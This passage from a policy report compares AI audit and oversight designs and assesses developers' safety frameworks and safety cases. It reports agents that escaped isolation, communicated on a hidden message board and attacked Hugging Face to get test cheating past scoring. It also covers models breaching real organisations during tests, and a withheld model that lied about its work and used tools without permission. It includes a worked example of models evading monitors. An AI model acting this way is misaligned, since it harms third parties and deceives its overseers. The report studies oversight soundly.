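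A regulatory market needs a measurable outcome almost as much as a product rule does. Without one, the government has to judge the private regulators' methods, which requires much of the expertise it hoped to get from them.

### Protection from lawsuits

A government can also reward developers for accepting oversight rather than require it. Dean Ball, who later wrote about entity-based regulation with Ramakrishnan, proposed this in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers who volunteer. Certification would protect a developer from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. Singer and colleagues note that Ball has since joined OpenAI.

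The bargain has some appeal because a developer would know in advance what counted as adequate care, whereas a jury decides this only after harm has occurred. The government would also gain some oversight of companies that it lacked the votes or the legal power to regulate directly.

The main objection is that the protection weakens liability where liability could work. In the earlier example, the prospect of lawsuits made it worthwhile for a firm to spend $10 million on care. If a certificate blocks the lawsuits, that incentive disappears. The firm will then take care only if the certifier would notice carelessness, and certifiers often miss it.

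The objection applies only to victims of misuse who can trace the harm to a particular model, for example because police find the attacker's conversations with it. Ball's protection covers only misuse, so a company that received wrong tax advice could still sue. A hospital that cannot tell which model its attackers used could not sue even without the protection. A developer that already expects few successful lawsuits would also gain little from a certificate, so the offer would attract the developers with the most legal exposure and might not attract the most dangerous ones.

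California considered a similar bargain. The original version of its SB 813 could have protected certified developers in civil suits, according to the summary in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. The law that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 gives them much weaker protection, so they keep most of their reason to take care. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard the law identifies is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A law-firm summary on Mondaq suggests that courts may treat the audit as a mitigating factor.

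### California's rules for auditors

SB 813 creates a voluntary tier of auditors called independent verification organisations (IVOs). The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for designating them. It must at least consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, has expert staff, manages conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the firms it assesses. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation, for example because it misrepresented something in an audit report or had poor cybersecurity.

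A developer may pay an IVO at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. This rule prevents the crudest form of bribery, but a developer can still hire a more agreeable IVO the following year. The same freedom to switch auditors was the main weakness of the old audits in Gujarat.

Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its standards, its methods and any changes in its governance or funding that bear on its independence. It may remove trade secrets and security details, but must explain what kind of information it removed and keep the full version for five years. The reports do not have to include what the IVO found at any developer.

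The companion law, AB 1405, covers a wider group of auditors. From January 2029, auditors must join a public register before they sell or conduct an audit of the controls that a firm needs to comply with state AI law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

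Registered auditors must refuse work if a financial or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. According to Mondaq, they also may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the developer in the previous 12 months. Legislators were more lenient about auditors taking jobs with the developers they audit. An earlier version of the bill barred this for 12 months after the audit, but the final version bars auditors only from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

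Under AB 1405, the auditor must give the audited firm a report covering the results, the audit's limitations, remedies for any deficiencies and whether the firm followed its internal safety standards. The auditor must keep the report and supporting documents for at least ten years. A second examiner could use this record, although the bill does not provide for routine re-checks. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the rules because their own board already disciplines them.

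Neither law requires any developer to undergo an audit. SB 813 says so explicitly, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote it, describes it as a voluntary framework. California has therefore regulated auditors but left developers, their investors and their lawyers to decide whether to seek audits.

### What the governor's experts recommended

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought the deadline for the IVO criteria forward to May 2027 and moved the opening of the register from 2029 to 2027. The order also asked for expert advice on stricter rules. According to Random Lengths News, the proposals included:

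- making frontier developers host an IVO in their laboratories
- having an IVO verify their safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- creating a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an IVO would test continually
- counting loss-of-control incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, as critical safety incidents.

The Government Operations Agency published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 16. Hadfield was one of its four outside advisers, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The report recommends that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards, and that developers undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

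Licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) would turn the standards into test procedures, run ongoing assessments and give the state their unredacted findings, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or skill. The state should also consider assigning evaluations to IVOs itself, instead of letting developers hire them. The report proposes that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and that the government be able to limit this use.

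This resembles a regulatory market, but the state would keep more control. Mandatory standards would make it harder for private regulators to compete by requiring less of developers, and state assignment would stop developers from choosing a lenient regulator. The state would also see findings that SB 813 lets an IVO share only with its client. The system would still depend on the state's ability to write good standards for risks that nobody can measure well.

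The report proposes shortening the usual deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours and extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Officials could also order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and the developer could ask a court to suspend the order. Developers would have to show in advance that they could shut their models down if ordered to.

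The recommendations are not law. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to work with the legislature on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", CalMatters reports. He did not mention compulsory audits in that promise, so their prospects are less clear. Like SB 53, the recommendations address only catastrophic risk, although some of the advisers argue that credentialed auditors could later test for other harms.

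### Compulsory audits and voluntary pledges

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to have an outside firm audit them every year, starting in 2028. An annual audit has the sampling problem described above, but it guarantees that someone from outside the company will ask for the records.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when the law requires an assessment. Assessors may then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries more that voluntary tests will be done for show, and thinks that strong legal requirements can prevent this. Gujarat's unreliable audits were compulsory, which suggests that a legal requirement alone is not enough to make audits reliable.

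Developers have also made their own promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026).

An evaluator working inside an AI company could see much that a visitor would miss. Staff at PIP, a French breast implant maker, could hide industrial silicone before an announced inspection, but an AI developer would struggle to hide a rushed release from someone who had worked alongside its engineers for months. An evaluator on site could still judge poorly, though. Inspectors in American meat plants were present during slaughter but could not tell whether the safety plan was adequate.

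Embedded evaluators may also come to see the developer's staff as colleagues. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at nuclear plants, limits this risk by normally reassigning them within seven years. It also employs them, so the plant cannot remove them. A developer that hosts evaluators voluntarily can end the arrangement, and it has the strongest reason to do so when they have found a serious problem.

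The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is voluntary too. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. An external auditor who reported to a board committee could still tell directors bad news that managers had kept from them, though the public might never hear it.

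### Government inspectors

Under the European Union's AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model, including its source code. Developers cannot choose a more lenient regulator instead. ARI's proposal for federal examiners would give an American agency a similar role.

Qualified public inspectors are hard to recruit because governments struggle to match the salaries of people who can judge frontier AI. A political leader may also want inspectors to help a favoured company or punish another, though published standards and appeals to a court would make this harder.

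The shortage of experts also affects private auditors. Since the Carnegie report, one of its authors has joined Anthropic and another has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. Ball, one of the report's advisers, joined OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge, but they also mean an auditor may be assessing a future employer.

### Comparing the designs

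| Design | Who assigns the examiner | Who pays | Who re-checks | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reports under SB 53 | No outside examiner | The developer | Nobody routinely | The public sees the framework and the developer's summaries |
| Audits under SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer | The developer | Nobody routinely; the state can investigate an auditor | The developer |
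| Regulatory market | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The government, by monitoring outcomes | Depends on the licence |
| California's November recommendations | Possibly the state | The developer | The state could, with enough expert staff | The state, unredacted |
| Evaluators under the September pledges | The developer | Depends on the agreement | Nobody, unless the developer admits a second group | Depends on the agreement |
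| EU inspection | The Commission | The public | Courts can review its decisions | The Commission |

Most of these designs are weakest on re-checks, which probably mattered a lot in Gujarat. A state could copy them by randomly choosing a few audits and having a second team repeat part of the work from the same records. There would be few audits, since there are few frontier developers. The second team would need the same access as the first, and a law could require developers to grant it.

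Random assignment of auditors would help less with a handful of AI developers than it did with Gujarat's hundreds of plants. If three qualified auditors shared six developers, each would return to the same developer every three years on average, and would remember how the developer had behaved last time. An auditor could still gain from leniency, particularly if its staff hoped to work for the developer, which makes the second team more important.

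Outsiders would also need some published information to re-check an evaluator's work. Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of their work. Publishing everything could reveal how to get around a safeguard or steal a model. A regulator could instead publish what the auditor examined, how much time it had, what the developer refused to show and which promises the developer broke. It could share the technical details only with other evaluators who have secure access.

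## Do AI developers' safety processes make their systems safer?

The evidence that AI developers' safety frameworks make their systems safer is weaker than the evidence officials had that handwashing prevented infections when they told midwives to do it. To get comparable evidence, researchers would have to compare the harm caused by many developers over many years. But there are only a few frontier developers, the oldest frameworks date from 2023, and the disasters they mainly address have not happened. The available evidence consists of ratings of the frameworks and a few cases from 2026 in which a developer's process visibly failed or worked.

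### Rating the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety frameworks that 12 companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They used 65 criteria, adapted from established practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company's decisions. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% for not mentioning a practice to 100% for describing it perfectly. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

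Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Low scores are unsurprising because the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice. But a company that copied the best provision among the 12 companies for each criterion would have scored 54%, so most of them could have done much better. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and almost none described a way to look for new kinds of risk.

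The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, rates companies' behaviour more broadly. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents, test results and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The table compares the two ratings for the five companies that appear in both.

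| Developer | Stelling and colleagues, framework | Future of Life Institute, framework | Future of Life Institute, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

Both ratings put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they differ on Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues credited Meta for describing specific ways its models could cause a catastrophe, and marked Google DeepMind down for vague wording. Some companies also revised their frameworks between the two assessments.

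### What the scores leave out

A framework can score well even if the practices it describes are poor. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could define a clear threshold for dangerous capabilities but set it so high that a dangerous model would reach customers without crossing it. Judging whether a threshold is low enough would require internal documents and data on how well the safeguards work.

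The scores are also based on what companies promise to do, which may differ from what they do. In its framework, xAI promised to share the results of its safety evaluations, but it released Grok 4 without the usual document that reports them. Outsiders noticed this lapse but would probably have missed a skipped internal test, so they cannot reliably score how well a company keeps its promises. They can easily tell whether a company has published a framework, though, and six other companies that had agreed in Seoul to publish one had not done so when Stelling and colleagues made their assessment.

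The companies with the best ratings also had some of the most serious known incidents of 2026. The Future of Life Institute's experts ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it ran a wide range of tests. About five weeks after the experts' deadline for evidence, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one of the company's tests. Anthropic, which ranked first overall, disclosed the same month that its models had broken into three organisations. These incidents do not show that good ratings go with unsafe behaviour, because OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the most capable models, test them hard, and reported what went wrong. A company that tested less or did not report incidents would have fewer known ones.

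Even with complete records, it would take years to establish whether developers' safety processes make their systems safer. Suppose six developers with good processes each have a 5% chance of a serious incident in any year, and six with poor processes each have a 10% chance. After five years, there would still be about a 31% chance that the group with good processes had had at least as many incidents as the other group.

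### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It had removed many of the models' usual safeguards to test their hacking skills. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board and that some agents had reached the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on June 27, and that staff traced it to the message board but decided that the test could continue.

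In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's security team repaired the affected system, which also wiped the message board, and then restarted the tests. The leaders handling the outage did not know how significant the message board was. Within days the agents had built a new message board and begun the attack.

OpenAI discovered the fault only through its outcome. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible after they had also broken into its internal systems and set off another alert.

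An earlier audit might have found that OpenAI was not running its monitoring software on these tests. The software checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI later ran the current version on the records and concluded that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

Whether an auditor would have noticed the gap depends on what they checked. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on staff's use of its models and on its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, so an auditor who checked only whether it followed its own priorities could have found nothing wrong. Asking where capable models were running with the fewest safeguards would probably have led the auditor to the cybersecurity tests. The records of the June alert would also have given the auditor a reason to ask why the tests had continued.

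A regulator who tested only the version customers use would have seen a much safer system than the one running inside OpenAI. The company later found that the instructions and software around the model in ChatGPT could make it over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test. This is strong evidence for overseeing what developers do before release, though it does not show which oversight would have worked.

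### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies risks from AI, to investigate the agents' behaviour. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of the agents' work from July 7 to 13, including the agents' reasoning. The two groups found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 had joined the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce answers to the test by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could get their cheating past it. Press reports had suggested instead that they wanted to steal the answers.

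The investigators took no payment, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded most questions about the company's process. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) explains that the investigators did not assess the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. The public therefore has independent evidence about the agents' motives, but relies mostly on OpenAI's account of why its staff did not stop the agents.

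METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. These researchers could run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for the origins of the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By May 2026, METR had documented 44 incidents across major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Comparing many investigations could show which safeguards tend to fail, much as crash investigations do in aviation.

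After the attack, OpenAI began requiring software to monitor the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. Staff who receive a severe alert are supposed to pause the work if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

These changes did not prevent another lapse. On September 20, a model in training got around its network restrictions and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The reported consequences were much smaller than in July, but one lapse is too little evidence to show that the new process was the reason.

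### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The breaches dated back to April. Anthropic had set up the tests incorrectly, so the models could reach real systems, and any checks it made beforehand had missed the error.

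A process audit is best at finding this kind of fault. An inspector can check whether a test is connected to the internet, just as one could have checked for the missing bolts on the 737 MAX, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped partly through flaws that nobody knew about. An audit of Anthropic's written framework would not have helped, because Anthropic's mistake was in the setup of particular tests.

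A better test setup would have protected the three organisations, but it would not have changed how the models behaved. A model that attacks a real company when a test setup allows it may do the same when a customer gives it too much access. Developers therefore need to fix both the test and the model.

### A model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did worse than its predecessor on internal tests of how well it followed people's wishes. It was more often dishonest about what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems gave these reasons in a Wall Street Journal interview, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

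OpenAI's decision not to release the model is some of the best public evidence that a developer's safety process can stop a product. OpenAI held it back even though, in Mowshowitz's view, Anthropic had the stronger model at the time. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait, since customers dislike an assistant that lies about its work and the company had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier. Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. The case is much weaker evidence that a developer would hold back a model that pleased its customers but endangered other people.

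The tests also caught only problems that OpenAI knew how to look for. Earlier in 2026, it let some employees use a model designed to work on long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that they saw failures its tests had missed. The company paused access, used the failures to design new tests and added monitoring before it restored limited access. A small trial revealed problems that no test or audit had revealed beforehand, which supports staged release.

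### When a company rewrites its own standard

A developer that finds its safety framework too demanding can change it. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally committed the company to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Anthropic weakened this pledge in a new version of the policy in February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

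Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the careful company could no longer study the most advanced models. Its new policy drops the old pledge and relies more on published plans for safety work and regular risk reports. The public could learn more about the company's actual risks from these than from a pledge, especially one the company no longer intended to keep.

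The argument is strongest when rivals are close behind and much less careful. But Anthropic itself judges whether it has a significant lead. If two leading developers adopt the same exception and neither is far ahead, neither has to pause, however dangerous their models become. Stelling and colleagues warned of this problem before the rewrite, when they found that several companies measured their risks relative to competitors' risks. The Future of Life Institute's experts recommended that Anthropic reverse the change. They also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped similar pledges.

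Companies have nevertheless paused since then. Besides OpenAI's 11-day halt, Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic said the decision was unrelated to any security incident. Companies can evidently pause without a binding promise, but outsiders cannot count on them to do so again.

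Other revisions raise the same difficulty. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said the framework would focus on risks that met five criteria, including being measurable and causing immediate or irreversible harm. It said it would handle persuasion through other policies. A company may have good reasons to narrow its framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a retreat unless the company publishes each change with its justification.

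Some developers now have both a compliance framework and a voluntary one. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May that explains how it meets California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. Its older Preparedness Framework remains in force and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025. A state would probably find it harder to punish a company for breaking a promise that appeared only in the voluntary framework, so the rules with legal force may be less demanding.

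### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long used safety cases. Like a safety framework, a safety case describes what a company will do, but it also has to explain why doing this keeps the risk low enough, which a framework can leave out.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument that a developer could make about an advanced AI system:

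- It is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- Controls such as monitoring would stop it.
- It could cause a catastrophe but can be trusted not to.
- AI advisers that have proved credible judge it to be safe.

A constructed example shows what such an argument has to establish. Suppose a model tries to escape in one training run out of 100, the barriers around it fail in one attempt out of 50, and monitoring misses one escape out of 20. If these failures are independent, the chance of an undetected escape in any run is

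0.01 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1 in 100,000.

But a model clever enough to get past the barriers may also be good at avoiding the monitor. If the monitor misses half of the models that get out, the chance of an undetected escape rises to 1 in 10,000. If the monitor is off, as it was in OpenAI's July tests, the chance is 1 in 5,000. A good safety case would need evidence for each number, evidence about whether the failures are independent, and proof that the monitor was running. A reviewer could easily have checked in July whether the monitor was on.

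OpenAI endorsed the idea two months after the attack, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026). It said companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to analyse rigorously than aircraft or nuclear plants.

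Its guidelines try to make the review more than a formality. Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives the main steps:

1. The training team writes the safety case, covering how it trains the model to behave, how it contains it and how it monitors it.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders review the case, and each of them can veto the training run.
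4. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.
5. Staff prepare to pause all affected training if they discover something that invalidates the case, such as a new security flaw.

Auditors would get enough access to check the argument, and the company would publish its findings after serious incidents. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before public release. The company also has its strongest models continually try to escape from its research systems. These attempts could provide real failure rates for the argument.

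Mowshowitz thinks that carrying out the guidelines in full would be a huge improvement but might not be enough. They have clear gaps. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they cover training but not the use of finished models. The dissenter and the leaders with a veto work for the company that wants to train the model. And a case can only address dangers that somebody has thought of, and Stelling and colleagues found that companies had almost no process for discovering new ones.

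Evidence about a model's intentions is especially weak because models can recognise when they are being tested. To address this, OpenAI's guidelines have developers track how often models recognise tests and stop training if the rate exceeds a set level. Another criticism, from specialists in safety assurance, is that AI researchers have made too little use of methods developed in other safety-critical fields. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes this case and applies those methods to a model that hides its aims.

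Those other fields also show that a safety case can miss a fatal danger. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but the official inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed the danger that caused the fire. They had also left about 40% of the hazards they listed unresolved.

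On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed extending the idea to the whole industry. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before their models passed each agreed level of capability, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first level would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor their models. OpenAI suggested measuring capability with a combination of perplexity (how well a model predicts the next piece of text) and other tests. InfoCom reports that the proposal does not settle how it would be enforced and that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures. OpenAI's chief scientist has acknowledged that such figures are hard to compare between companies.

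### Is it all paperwork?

The Nimrod's safety case is an example of symbolic compliance. The sociologist Lauren Edelman (not the Edelman who studied TRUSTe) gave the best-known account of how such compliance develops. In 1992 she examined how American employers responded to civil rights law, which defined discrimination vaguely, emphasized procedures and was weakly enforced. Employers created anti-discrimination offices and policies, which showed that they took the law seriously but did not necessarily change whom they hired or promoted. In later work, she and her colleagues found that judges increasingly accepted these offices and policies as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked, so employers had in effect helped to write the standard that courts applied to them.

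Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that as audits spread through British public life, auditors increasingly checked an organisation's systems of control rather than its work. In his account, organisations then reshaped themselves to be easy to audit, and an audit could reassure the public even if nobody had looked at the quality of teaching or medical care.

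The conditions Edelman described are present in AI. California's law lets developers choose their own thresholds, mainly regulates procedure, and sets fines that are low for companies of their size. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks are better suited to improving a company's internal work than to holding it accountable. If courts treat an audited framework as proof of reasonable care, developers could also end up defining that standard.

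Defenders of written frameworks reply that critics can accuse a company of breaking a promise only if it made one. Critics could condemn Anthropic's rewrite because the old pledge was clear, and xAI's missing document was a lapse because xAI had promised to publish it. Stelling and colleagues argue that if companies stated how much risk they would accept, everyone could see when they raised the limit. California can now fine a developer for breaking its own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. These advantages apply mainly to precise promises and to lapses that someone outside the safety team can discover.

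Frontier developers' processes are also more than symbolic. A company that only wanted to look careful would probably not stop training its best models for 11 days or cancel a release. But on June 27, the tests continued even though OpenAI had a security alert and staff on call.

Research on employers suggests that making someone responsible for a goal does more than training. In 2006 Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared 708 American workplaces over three decades. Diversity training for managers was followed by little change in who became a manager. The share of women and Black people in management rose more at employers that made a person or committee responsible for progress. The comparison with AI developers is loose, because management jobs are much easier to count than averted AI disasters. Still, it is a reason to check whether a developer has someone whose job is to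 stop dangerous projects and who has the authority to do it. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' frameworks on whether the company had an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic got 75%, and the median was zero.
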